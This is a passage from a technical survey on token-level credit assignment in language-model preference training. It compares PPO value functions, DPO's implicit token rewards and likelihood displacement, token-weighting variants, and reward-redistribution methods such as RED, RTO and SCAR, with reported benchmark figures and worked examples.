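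Ahmadian and colleagues tested how much PPO should rely on its value function's predictions, using human-preference data about helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with λ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, where a lower λ means relying more on the predictions. The reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell steadily as λ fell. They conclude that the noise reduction from a lower λ isn't worth the bias when the policy is a pre-trained model. The result also suggests that the predictions were poor, because a lower λ introduces bias only when they are wrong.

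### Comparing predictions with sampled endings

One can check a value function by stopping a response partway, having the policy finish it many times, and comparing the average reward with the prediction. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) did this for mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and estimated the true value at each reasoning step from 256 continuations.

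For a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems, the predictions of PPO's value function started out poor and improved until about 65% were within 0.05 of the true value. Some errors were large, with high predictions for nearly hopeless steps and low ones for promising steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the value function gave the best one the highest prediction. For most of training, it did so about 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

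Despite this weakness, PPO's value functions scored between 0.7 and 0.9 on *explained variance*, a common statistic that measures the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. One likely reason for the high scores is that problems differ greatly in difficulty, so a network can explain much of the variation by recognizing hard problems, even if it can't tell which step in a solution helped.

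Explained variance is more informative about noise. At λ = 1, the value function serves only as a baseline, and *Le Critique* (2026) notes that explained variance then directly measures how much of the advantages' variance the baseline removes. A negative value means that subtracting the value function's predictions adds noise. *EVPO* (2026) found that the sign of explained variance reliably predicts whether a value function helps or hurts training.

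VinePPO replaces the value network with sampling. The policy samples nine continuations from the start of each reasoning step, and their average reward is the value estimate. The change in this estimate across a step is the advantage of every token in the step. In one solution, the model misidentified the quantity it had to solve for. That step received an advantage of −0.6, and the later steps, which followed correctly from the mistake, received 0.

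About 70–90% of VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 of the true value throughout training, partly because many steps are easy to estimate. When the true chance of success is 50%, nine samples can't give an estimate that close, since the nearest possible results are 4/9 and 5/9. Most of the accurate estimates must therefore come from steps after which the policy nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

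The method nonetheless improved training. VinePPO got higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO with two models on two sets of mathematics problems. The extra sampling made each training step slower, but it needed fewer steps to match PPO's best accuracy on the competition problems:

| Model | Time per step, PPO | Time per step, VinePPO | Reduction in steps | Reduction in total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
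| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 s | 380 s | 9-fold | 3-fold |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 s | 583 s | 2.8-fold | 1.5-fold |

VinePPO also saved the memory needed for a value network, which was 112 GB for the larger model. The two methods also differed in how they used their values. PPO used λ = 1, the best setting in a search from 0.95 to 1, while VinePPO used the change in value across each step, as λ = 0 does. The gain therefore comes from both having more accurate values and relying on them more.

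### Giving the value function other attempts

The value networks in the 2024 tests received only the problem and the solution so far. To predict well, a network has to infer what a correct answer looks like and how the policy is likely to continue. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a typical failure in mathematics, in which the predictions fell when a solution reached a contradiction but not at the earlier error that caused it. With a low λ, PPO would then penalize the sentence that exposed the error rather than the error itself.

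Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, gave the value function more information. They had a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model write 32 solutions to each problem. When the value function assessed one solution, its input also included the others and their rewards. The policy never receives these other solutions or rewards, so it can work normally after training.

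The value function's input must leave out the solution being assessed. If the input included that solution's reward, the value function could output the reward at every token, and the score minus the prediction would always be zero. As a check, Manvi and colleagues trained a version that was given the reward. Its training error fell to zero, and on new problems its predictions did not correlate with those of the version that wasn't.

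They then compared predictions with the average result of eight sampled continuations, at nine points in each of 16 solutions. These are the squared errors:

| Part of the solution | Standard value function | With other attempts |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Middle third | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Last third | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The standard value function did very badly in the middle, since always guessing 0.5 can't produce a squared error above 0.25. The sample is small, but a separate comparison of training losses supports the same conclusion. Providing other attempts reduced the loss more than providing the correct answer, which suggests that information about the policy's behavior is useful in addition to the right answer.

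To test training, they used both kinds of value function in PPO with 1,024 new solutions:

| Method | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.5% | 72.4% |
| GRPO | 19.0% | 79.6% |
| PPO, standard, λ = 0.99 | 17.3% | 78.9% |
| PPO, with other attempts, λ = 0.99 | 16.6% | 79.8% |
| PPO, standard, λ = 0 | 11.5% | 71.5% |
| PPO, with other attempts, λ = 0 | 29.3% | 84.7% |

PPO did worse when it relied entirely on the standard value function's predictions, and much better when it relied entirely on those of the better value function. At λ = 0.99, the better predictions made little difference. In solutions thousands of tokens long, most tokens' credit at this λ is mainly the sum of the TD errors of the next hundred or so tokens, which blurs the credit between neighbours. Manvi and colleagues attribute the small difference to a high λ falling back on the final reward, but in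 such long solutions this happens only near the end.

Both value functions had learned from a large set of earlier solutions, so the comparison between them is fairer than the one with GRPO, which didn't use those solutions. The value function also stayed fixed while the policy learned from one small batch. In longer training, its predictions would become outdated as the policy changed.

*Privy to the Foil* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoided that limitation by updating the value function throughout training. The value function was also given extra input, usually one successful and one failed attempt from the current batch. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 50.3% accuracy on five mathematics tests, compared with 43.5% with ordinary PPO and 45.2% with GRPO. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 51.6%, compared with 47.9% with ordinary PPO and 48.3% with GRPO.

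A value function is less useful when each update draws on many responses. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models and the rest on simulated control tasks. PPO generally did better with small batches. In mathematics, once batches reached 1,024 responses, GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its value function's predictions and matched the versions that relied on them less. Larger batches average out GRPO's noise, but they can't remove the bias that wrong predictions introduce into PPO. PPO didn't keep its lead even though these value functions received a reference answer and a worked solution as input.

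All these accuracy measurements and gains for language models come from tasks with checkable results, mostly mathematics. Manvi and colleagues leave other kinds of reward to future work. With human preferences, a reward model would score the other attempts, and its scores would reflect any bias it has towards praise.

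## Where does DPO put the credit?

During training, DPO gives every token of the preferred response the same positive coefficient and every token of the rejected response the same negative one. If both responses open with the same words, the positive and negative terms for those words cancel. The trained policy's probabilities still change much more for some tokens than for others, and researchers read these changes as credit. In a few published examples, the changes identify factual errors. But in broader measurements, the tokens with the largest changes vary during training, and among common tokens, the end-of-response token loses the most probability.

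### One coefficient for each pair

DPO starts from the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective in the first section. If a response has score r, the best policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives r = β log(π* / π_ref) + β log Z. Z depends only on the prompt, so it drops out of the difference between two scores. DPO puts the policy under training in place of π* and fits this difference, the *margin*, to the raters' choices:

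m = β × [log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))]

The loss is −log σ(m), whose slope with respect to m is −σ(−m). The reference model is frozen, so a training step moves the policy's parameters in proportion to

βσ(−m) × [Σ ∇ log π(chosen tokens) − Σ ∇ log π(rejected tokens)]

The coefficient is therefore βσ(−m) for each chosen token and −βσ(−m) for each rejected one. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so every margin starts at zero. With β at 0.1, the coefficient's magnitude is then 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. It falls to about 0.012 if the margin reaches 2 and rises to about 0.088 if the margin falls to −2. The margin depends on the pair as a whole, so every token in the same response has the same coefficient.

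Suppose a rater prefers "Great question! It is Canberra, not Sydney." to "Great question! It is Sydney, not Canberra." The two replies contain the same words in a different order. Counting each word as a token, the first update has these coefficients:

| Token | Text before it | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Each word of "Great question! It is" | Same in both replies | +0.05 − 0.05 = 0 |
| "Canberra" | "… It is" | +0.05 |
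| "Sydney" | "… It is" | −0.05 |
| "not" | "… It is Canberra," | +0.05 |
| "not" | "… It is Sydney," | −0.05 |
| "Sydney" | "… It is Canberra, not" | +0.05 |
| "Canberra" | "… It is Sydney, not" | −0.05 |

Each word in the opening follows the same text in both replies, so its gradient is the same in both and cancels exactly. The two uses of "not" follow different text, so their gradients don't cancel exactly. One update makes "not" more likely after "Canberra," and the other makes it less likely after "Sydney,". The two updates may still largely offset each other, because the contexts are similar and the parameters are shared.

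Equal coefficients produce unequal changes in the logits, the raw scores from which the probabilities are computed. Where the replies split, the update raises the logit of "Canberra" by 0.05, lowers that of "Sydney" by 0.05 and leaves all others unchanged, regardless of the probabilities. After the split, as in GRPO, a token's logit changes less the more probable the token already is: if "not" has a probability of 0.9 after "Canberra,", its logit rises by only 0.005.

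If the rejected reply had been only "It is Sydney.", the pushes on the greeting would no longer cancel, and each word of the greeting would get the same +0.05 as "Canberra". GRPO can correct this mistake when the policy later writes the greeting before a wrong answer. Standard DPO can correct it only if the fixed dataset contains enough rejected replies with greetings. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) quotes a pair from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, in which both responses are "Female." The model learns nothing from this pair because its margin is always zero and every push cancels.

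### The log ratio as a token reward

A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so the margin is too. Each token contributes its *implicit reward*, β log[π(token) / π_ref(token)]. Rafailov and colleagues showed what this number means once training has found the best policy.

Their argument uses two quantities from reinforcement learning. Q*(s, a) is the most total reward the policy can still obtain after adding token a to text s, allowing for the KL penalty. V*(s) is the corresponding value before choosing a token. With this kind of penalty, the best policy is

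π*(a | s) = exp([Q*(s, a) − V*(s)] / β)

This is the softmax of Q*/β, and a language model also produces its probabilities as a softmax of logits. One can therefore treat any language model's logits, multiplied by β, as the Q-function of some reward. Combining the formula with the relation between the value before a token and the value after it gives

β log[π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

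so the implicit reward is the original token reward shaped with V* as the potential.

For example, suppose β = 1 and, after "It is", the reference model gives "Canberra" and "Sydney" a probability of 0.5 each. The finished reply scores 2 if it names Canberra and 0 otherwise, and nothing later affects the score. Then V* is log(0.5e² + 0.5e⁰) ≈ 1.43 before the city, 2 after "Canberra" and 0 after "Sydney".

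| Token | Reference probability | Best policy's probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.5 | 0.88 | +0.57 |
| "Sydney" | 0.5 | 0.12 | −1.43 |
| Anything after the city | Any | Same as reference | 0 |

All the credit goes to the city, even though the score arrives at the end and DPO's gradient had the same coefficient for every token. Many divisions of the credit fit the same totals, but the probabilities at each position must add up to 1, which narrows the choice. This requirement fully determines the division only if the policy is flexible enough and the data cover enough responses. With a limited set of pairs, the division also depends on how the network generalizes, and Rafailov and colleagues say that the training data determine how close the learned credit comes to the true credit.

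They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model that had learned only from judgments of whole summaries. In one post, a job applicant who had asked for $38,000 to $45,000 was offered $38,000 for an entry-level position. The researchers took a correct summary, changed the offer to $250,000 and the position to a management one, then coloured each token by its implicit reward. The false salary and the false position stood out, while the other tokens kept similar values. The second error was visible even though it came after the first.

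This evidence is qualitative, as the paper acknowledges, and comes from a few examples into which the researchers had inserted errors. The source post was also in the prompt, so the model could detect the errors by comparing texts. A mistaken step in a proof or a misleading emphasis would be harder to find. In *SparsePO*, Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues (2024) coloured tokens the same way for a model trained with DPO to write positive film reviews. Words such as "pretty" and "weak" had high values, but so did isolated tokens with no obvious connection to sentiment.

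Rafailov and colleagues also tested the Q-function interpretation indirectly. If the log probabilities already contain future reward, searching for a likely summary should find one with a high reward. Keeping the five most likely partial summaries at each step, instead of one, raised the win rate against the preferred summaries in the test data by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate. Other researchers have used a trained DPO model's token rewards to train a second policy with PPO.

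### Which tokens move, and when

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and averaged the log ratio of every token in the vocabulary over its occurrences in held-out UltraFeedback responses. Most tokens became less probable, and a small number changed far more than the rest. Among tokens that occurred at least 100 times, the token that ends a response fell the most.

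The upward and downward pushes on this token don't have to balance, even though it appears in every complete response, chosen or rejected, because the text before it is always different. The models with the largest drops generally wrote longer outputs, and Liu and colleagues infer that training had biased these models toward length.

A smaller β made the changes more extreme. It also makes the coefficient start smaller, but the coefficient doesn't shrink much until the margin is well above zero. A margin of 2 requires the two responses' log ratios to differ by 20 when β is 0.1 and by 200 when β is 0.01. The KL penalty applies to the whole response, so a few tokens can make up most of that difference. A token with a log ratio of −10 has become about 22,000 times less likely.

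Some of this movement helped. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with reference answers, the Mistral model's length-corrected score rose from 14.0 at β = 0.1 to 16.3 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.005 it fell to 12.4, and a second model, Tulu 2, degenerated.

The tokens with the largest implicit rewards also change during training. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with ordinary DPO on 2,000 examples and tracked 200 other examples across 15 checkpoints. They ranked tokens by the absolute value of the implicit reward. The top fifth early in training and the top fifth at the end overlapped by 56%, compared with about 20% expected by chance. In a separate run with their own method, which learns a weight for each token, the overlap was 33.6%.

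Earlier work had found large implicit rewards on punctuation and line breaks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this reflects an early stage of training and that the ranking improves later. Their overlap figures show that the ranking settles, but not whether it settles on the tokens raters cared about. They also found that implicit rewards fluctuated more where the reference model was uncertain, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between the model's entropy and the variance of the rewards over later checkpoints. A large implicit reward may therefore mean only that the position had many plausible continuations.

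In *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens in the responses of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They found that 69 token types, mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "and", made up 55.1% of all response tokens and 85.9% of the tokens that the two responses in a pair had in common. More than half of the terms in DPO's sum therefore belong to tokens that seem unlikely to decide a preference.

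To test whether they do, Saini and colleagues edited the responses and had a fixed reward model, PairRM, choose between the edited versions. They compared its choices with the original human labels:

| Text that PairRM compared | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Full responses | 67.8% |
| Frequent tokens only | 51.7% |
| Frequent tokens deleted | 61.4% |
| The same number of random tokens deleted | 56.7% |

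The second row is close to chance, which isn't surprising because only commas and articles are left of the response. The last two rows are more informative. Deleting frequent tokens did less damage than deleting the same number of random ones, though it still caused a 6-point drop. But this comparison only measures what PairRM can use from broken text. The 55.1% is also a share of tokens rather than of the gradient, and many frequent tokens are so predictable that DPO hardly moves their logits.

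### How the preferred response can become less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the margin, which can grow while the preferred response loses probability. Suppose the chosen reply is "Canberra is the capital." and the rejected one is "The capital is Canberra." With β at 0.1, this change would reduce the loss from 0.69 to 0.63:

| Reply | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.30 | 0.20 |
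| Rejected | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| All other replies | 0.40 | 0.75 |

Researchers call this *likelihood displacement*. The probability moves to replies that nobody compared, and here some of them may name Sydney.

The cause lies in the shared parameters. Let g_c be the gradient of the chosen reply's log probability and g_r that of the rejected reply's. DPO moves the parameters along g_c − g_r, so for a small step the log probabilities change in proportion to

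chosen: |g_c|² − g_c · g_r
rejected: g_c · g_r − |g_r|²

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the first controls how readily it names Canberra. Raising the first by one unit raises the chosen reply's log probability by 1 and the rejected reply's by 2. Raising the second by one unit raises only the rejected reply's log probability, by 1. Then g_c is (1, 0), g_r is (2, 1), and g_c · g_r is 2. Moving the parameters by g_c − g_r changes the chosen reply's log probability by 1 − 2 = −1 and the rejected reply's by 2 − 5 = −3. The margin grows, but the model now names Canberra less readily.

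Saini and colleagues call this coupling *gradient entanglement*, a term from a 2025 paper by Yuan and others. The chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely only if the dot product of their gradients, g_c and g_r, is smaller than both |g_c|² and |g_r|². If it exceeds |g_c|², the chosen response becomes less likely, and if it exceeds |g_r|², the rejected response becomes more likely.

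The risk is greatest when the responses are alike. Yang and colleagues give the example of "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler." and "Dan got coke out of the cooler." They computed the gradients for UltraFeedback's test pairs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had not yet been through DPO. The product was positive for 71.4% of pairs, but the chosen response's probability falls only if the product exceeds |g_c|², and they don't report how often it did. The product was smaller than |g_r|² in 81.7% of pairs. In nearly all the others, training on that pair alone would have raised the rejected response's probability.

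Rafailov and colleagues explain part of the decline in a way that doesn't depend on the pairs being similar. The implicit reward, averaged over tokens drawn from the reference model, equals −β times the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy, so it is negative whenever the two differ. In the two-city example above, the average is 0.5 × 0.57 − 0.5 × 1.43 = −0.43. Developers often produce the reference model by fine-tuning on the chosen responses. Those responses are then typical of the model's output, so their implicit rewards have to fall on average. When the researchers skipped this fine-tuning, the chosen responses' implicit rewards stayed above zero.

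A falling probability therefore doesn't prove that training has gone wrong, but it does mean that a positive margin is a poor predictor of what the policy will write. Liu and colleagues found that, at β = 0.1, the Mistral model's implicit reward was higher for the better response in 71.8% of validation pairs, but the model gave that response the higher probability in only 49.5%.

*DPO-Shift* reduces the decline by multiplying the rejected response's log ratio by a number slightly below 1, but this also shrinks the margin. Shared openings no longer cancel exactly, either. If both replies begin with "Great question!", a factor of 0.9 would give each of those words a net coefficient of 0.05 − 0.045 = 0.005 in the first update, instead of zero.

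### Changing the weights

Several methods keep DPO's pairs but change what each token contributes. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces TDPO, which still gives all the written tokens in a response the same coefficient. DPO moved the policy much further from the reference model on rejected responses than on chosen ones, so TDPO adds a penalty for changes to the full next-token distribution at each position of the rejected response. In the main version, the same measure on the chosen response is only a fixed baseline.

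SparsePO multiplies each token's log ratio and its KL term by learned weights. Small added layers compute these weights from the reference model's internal state, and many of them are exactly zero. Se-DPO starts with a short period of plain DPO, then learns weights with a tiny network whose inputs are the size of the token's current implicit reward and the reference model's entropy. It rescales the weights to average 1 within each response. Frequency masking, which involves no learning, gives zero weight to the most common token types (about 50 in the main experiments) but leaves them in the model's input. In TBPO, the position-by-position method of *TokenRatio*, every position has its own coefficient. The comparisons stop at the end of the shorter response, so the remaining tokens of the longer one get no direct credit.

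| Method | What it changes | Effect on a shared opening |
|---|---|---|
| TDPO | Adds a penalty along the rejected response | A pull back towards the reference model |
| SparsePO | Learned weights on log ratios and KL terms | Still cancels |
| Se-DPO | Weights that follow the implicit rewards | A small push remains, since each response has its own rescaling |
| Frequency masking | Zero weight for common token types | Still cancels |
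| TBPO | A separate comparison at each position | Still cancels |

Unequal weights create a theoretical problem. In plain DPO, the intermediate values V* cancel over a response, as any potential would. If neighbouring tokens have weights of 2 and 0.5, the value between them no longer cancels, and the total depends partly on how promising the unfinished text was. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge a leftover term of this kind and call their objective an approximation. Se-DPO is also somewhat circular, because it tends to favour further changes to the tokens whose probabilities have already changed most.

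Saini and colleagues compared several of these methods on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are win rates corrected for length, with uncertainties of about 0.7 points. MT-Bench is a set of conversations that a stronger model grades out of 10.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.4% | 7.66 |
| TDPO | 50.0% | 7.85 |
| SparsePO | 51.4% | 7.80 |
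| Frequency masking | 53.1% | 7.89 |

Frequency masking did best, but the result is fragile. Masking about 25 types lowered the AlpacaEval 2 figure to 48.2%, and masking about 100 lowered it to 42.7%, both worse than DPO. If common tokens only added noise, masking half of them should have brought part of the benefit. Masking 50 random types made almost no difference, but this is a weak control because random types occur far less often. The masking does seem to affect entanglement, because the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses were less alike at every measured checkpoint when the frequent tokens' terms were left out.

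TDPO had looked stronger in its original test, on HH-RLHF with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Zeng and colleagues reported an accuracy of 67.3%, against 59.4% for DPO, and much more varied responses, with an entropy of 4.9 against 3.2. SparsePO's results were mixed. After training a small model on HH-RLHF, Christopoulou and colleagues reported an average score of 6.65 on a set of reasoning and instruction-following tests, above DPO's 5.74 but below the 7.22 the model scored before preference training. DPO did better than SparsePO on HumanEval, a programming test. They remark that it is hard to say which tokens make a program run, since the whole structure has to be right.

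Nguyen and colleagues found that TBPO raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average score on six knowledge and reasoning tests to 70.5%, compared with 66.2% for DPO and 67.9% for TDPO. On 200 HH-RLHF prompts, TBPO's responses were also shorter than the other methods' and won more comparisons.

Se-DPO had the largest gains over DPO and also the clearest loss. Zhao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two sets of preferences, with either PairRM or another reward model, ArmoRM, ranking the responses. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult user requests:

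| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 21.4% | 7.9 |
| DPO, PairRM | 41.7% | 30.4% | 8.0 |
| Se-DPO, PairRM | 47.2% | 42.6% | 7.4 |
| DPO, ArmoRM | 40.8% | 36.2% | 8.2 |
| Se-DPO, ArmoRM | 50.6% | 43.3% | 6.9 |

Longer answers account for only part of the AlpacaEval 2 gain. With ArmoRM, Se-DPO's answers were about a fifth longer than DPO's, but Se-DPO still led by 47.4% to 38.2% after a correction for length. But on MT-Bench, Se-DPO scored below the model it started from. The PairRM version scored over 9 for writing and role-play but only 3.9 for mathematics, 4.6 for coding and 4.5 for reasoning. Without the same breakdown for DPO, it is unclear how much of the drop came from those subjects. Zhao and colleagues also trained a smaller Llama model by adjusting only a small set of added parameters. That model scored 8.3 on MT-Bench with Se-DPO,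 compared with 7.9 with DPO.

In that smaller model, computing the weights once and freezing them barely improved on DPO, while updating them throughout training worked much better. This supports the idea that useful weights depend on the current policy. But in these Se-DPO and masking experiments, reward models chose the preferred responses and language models judged most of the results, so the gains may not carry over to human raters.

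A different approach is to change the pairs. Jiang (2025), in *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models*, uses a language model to correct the undesired parts of a rejected response, pairs the corrected version with the original, and gives extra weight to the tokens that differ. Like the edits based on human highlights in the second section, these pairs make it much clearer which words the preference concerns. But the two responses are also more alike, and Saini and colleagues cite earlier work in which the chosen response's probability fell particularly often when the pair differed by only a few edits.

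## Does spreading the reward over tokens improve training?

Spreading a response's score over its tokens improved training in most published comparisons, but the gain depended on how each method divided the score. Some divisions worked worse than leaving the whole score on the last token. The methods compared here need no new human judgments because they use an existing reward model or set of preferences to estimate which parts of a response mattered. Researchers call this *reward redistribution* when the token rewards add up to the original score, apart from a constant for each prompt.

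### Attention, prefix scores and DPO

Attention-based credit (ABC), which Chan and others introduced in 2024, divides the reward model's final score among the tokens in proportion to the attention weights in the model's last layer. These weights control how much the computation at one position draws on every other position. The reward model already computes them when it scores a response, so they are the source of credit that takes the least extra computation.

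A token can have a large attention weight without raising the score. Cao and colleagues illustrate this with a film review that calls some scenes "disturbing to sit through" and then praises a "powerful and moving story". ABC gave significant credit to the final full stop and almost none to important earlier words. It also couldn't penalize the complaint, because attention weights are never negative.

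In product search, Nath and colleagues measured how well searching with each phrase of a query alone found the right products, which is a more direct measure than attention. Attention-based credit correlated with this measure at 0.078 and credit based on Owen values at 0.289, so even the better method matched it only loosely.

*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the reward model's scores for unfinished text. It runs the scoring layer at every token, not only the last, and sets each token's reward to the change that token makes to the score of the text so far. For the Canberra response, this gives the credits of 1, 3 and 2 that come from adding the units in the order they were written.

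This is potential-based shaping, with the prefix score as the potential, so it leaves the best policy unchanged.

The same property means that RED can improve training under PPO only by helping an imperfect value function. If the value function were exact, its predictions would shift by the prefix score, which would cancel the change in the rewards and leave every advantage the same as without RED.

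Li and colleagues trained three models on Nectar, a dataset of questions with ranked answers. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with those of the same model before reinforcement learning:

| Base model | Training | Reward model's score | GPT-4 preferred the trained model | GPT-4 preferred the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | PPO | 1.46 | 33.5% | 31.5% |
| LLaMA 7B | PPO with ABC | −0.43 | 28.5% | 31.5% |
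| LLaMA 7B | PPO with RED | 3.48 | 59.5% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | PPO | 3.97 | 38.0% | 25.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | PPO with ABC | 2.48 | 28.0% | 52.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | PPO with RED | 5.63 | 44.5% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | PPO | 4.16 | 28.5% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | PPO with RED | 4.50 | 33.5% | 28.5% |

RED raised the reward model's score for all three models, but GPT-4's judgments clearly improved only for the oldest, LLaMA. RED changed the trained model's lead over the original from 12.5 points to 13 with Llama 3, and from 6.5 to 5 with Qwen. On summaries of Reddit posts, the lead grew for LLaMA and Qwen and shrank slightly for Llama 3. ABC did worse than plain PPO on Nectar, which Li and colleagues attribute to attention weights misrepresenting what influenced the reward model's score.

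RED's token rewards can help even when they are imprecise. In one test, Li and colleagues added random noise to every token's reward, about as large as the variation in rewards within the response, and adjusted the last reward to keep the total the same. Training with these noisy rewards still worked better than training with a single reward at the end.

RED was also tested with two reward models at once, one for helpfulness and one for harm. With PPO, RED increased the share of safe responses in all four comparisons, though in one only from 67.2% to 67.3%. With RLOO, it raised the helpfulness score from 1.33 to 2.27 but lowered the share of safe responses from 44.2% to 37.0%.

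*Reinforced token optimization (RTO)* gets its token rewards from DPO. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, first train a model with DPO, then train a second policy with PPO. At each token, the second policy receives the DPO model's implicit reward and pays the usual KL penalty:

β₁ log(π_DPO / π_ref) − β₂ log(π / π_ref)

Here π is the policy being trained. The last token also receives a score from a small reward model, which helps prevent extremely long or short responses.

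RTO adds a second, token-by-token reward learned from preferences, rather than dividing the reward model's score among tokens. If β₁ and β₂ were equal and there were no final score, the best policy would be the DPO model. RTO's advantage over DPO must therefore come from the unequal weights, the final score or the path that training takes.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, RTO scored 27.0% on AlpacaEval 2 after a correction for length, compared with 19.5% for PPO and 17.4% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, corrected for style, RTO scored 20.3%, PPO 16.2% and DPO 13.2%. RTO also matched PPO's performance with an eighth of the data. But the PPO baseline learned from a single 8-billion-parameter reward model, while RTO combined a DPO model with a 1-billion-parameter reward model, so the comparison changed both the source of the reward and how it was distributed over tokens.

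Zhong and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect token rewards to help. With a vocabulary of A tokens and responses of length H, a learner given only total scores may have to try all Aᴴ responses to find the best one. With a reward for each token, it can abandon an opening once the rewards rule it out as the start of the best response. It then needs about A^(ξ+1) tries, where ξ is small if an ideal policy would give the best response a high probability. With 2 tokens, 3 positions and ξ = 1, that is about 4 tries instead of up to 8.

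The theorem assumes that the token rewards are the log probabilities of the ideal policy. A judgment of a whole response doesn't supply those probabilities, so the theorem shows that good token rewards help, but not whether they can be recovered from whole-response preferences.

### SCAR step by step

SCAR uses the Shapley value as a training reward. For each response that the policy writes, it works as follows:

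1. SCAR splits the response into units. These are single tokens in very short responses, phrases from a grammatical parse in medium ones, and sentences in long ones.
2. It keeps some of the units in their places, fills the other places with blank spaces, and has the reward model score the result. An empty response counts as 0.
3. It repeats this for other combinations and uses Owen values to estimate each unit's average contribution.
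4. It places each unit's credit on the unit's last token and mixes the credits with the original reward. The credits have weight α, and the full score on the last token has weight 1 − α.
5. PPO trains the policy on these rewards, with the usual KL penalty.

In the Canberra example, the Shapley values were 1.5 for "Great question!", 3.5 for "It is Canberra," and 1 for "not Sydney." With α at 0.8, the first two units get 1.2 and 2.8. The last gets 2.0, with 0.8 from its Shapley value and 1.2 from its share of the original reward, so the total is still 6.

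Cao and colleagues tested SCAR on three tasks. In the first, GPT-2 small continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier rewarded positive continuations. In the second, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model summarized Reddit posts. Its reward model, also with 1 billion parameters, was trained on 92,000 human preferences and matched about 74% of held-out ones. In the third, a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model followed instructions from Anthropic's helpfulness data, with a 3-billion-parameter reward model.

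All the methods used PPO and started from the same fine-tuned model on each task. The scores are averages over five random seeds, with standard deviations:

| Task | Whole score at the end | Equal shares | SCAR | Judge preferred SCAR to the whole score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6.86 ± 0.86 | 7.73 ± 0.02 | 9.27 ± 0.00 | Not tested |
| Summaries | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 1.68 ± 0.02 | 4.35 ± 0.11 | 61.2% |
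| Instructions | 6.93 ± 0.00 | 6.17 ± 0.00 | 7.31 ± 0.01 | 56.3% |

The equal shares are a useful control because they also give every token a reward. They helped on film reviews, made little difference on summaries and made results worse on instructions, so having many rewards can't by itself explain SCAR's results. SCAR also beat ABC, winning 60.3% of comparisons on summaries and 54.9% on instructions.

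The scores in the table come from the same reward models used to train the policies. They show that SCAR is better at raising a given score, which isn't necessarily the same as writing better text. As a separate check, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged comparisons of 1,000 summaries, and GPT-4 Turbo judged comparisons of answers to 1,000 instructions.

On summaries, SCAR's average lead was 2.75 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead that large should give the better summary about a 94% chance of winning. Variation between pairs would lower the average chance, but the judge's 61.2% is still far below 94%. So the summaries improved, but probably by much less than their reward scores suggest. On instructions, the lead of 0.38 points corresponds to about a 59% chance, close to the judge's 56.3%.

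### Does SCAR keep the best policy the same?

Cao and colleagues state as a theorem that a policy is optimal under SCAR's rewards exactly when it is optimal under the original reward. They cite potential-based shaping in their proof but never construct a potential. Instead, they add up SCAR's rewards over a complete response, use the efficiency axiom to show that the total equals the original score, and conclude that every policy has the same expected total under both rewards.

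If spreading the reward leaves each response's total unchanged, the ranking of complete responses stays the same, and so does the policy with the highest expected total. But PPO credits a token only with the rewards on that token and later ones, so the placement of the reward can still affect training.

Leaving out the earlier rewards is normally harmless because they are already fixed when the policy chooses the token, so omitting them has the same effect as subtracting a baseline. Under SCAR, however, the reward on an early unit depends on what the policy writes after it, because the Shapley value compares fragments that include later units.

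Suppose someone asks for Australia's capital and the reward model gives these scores:

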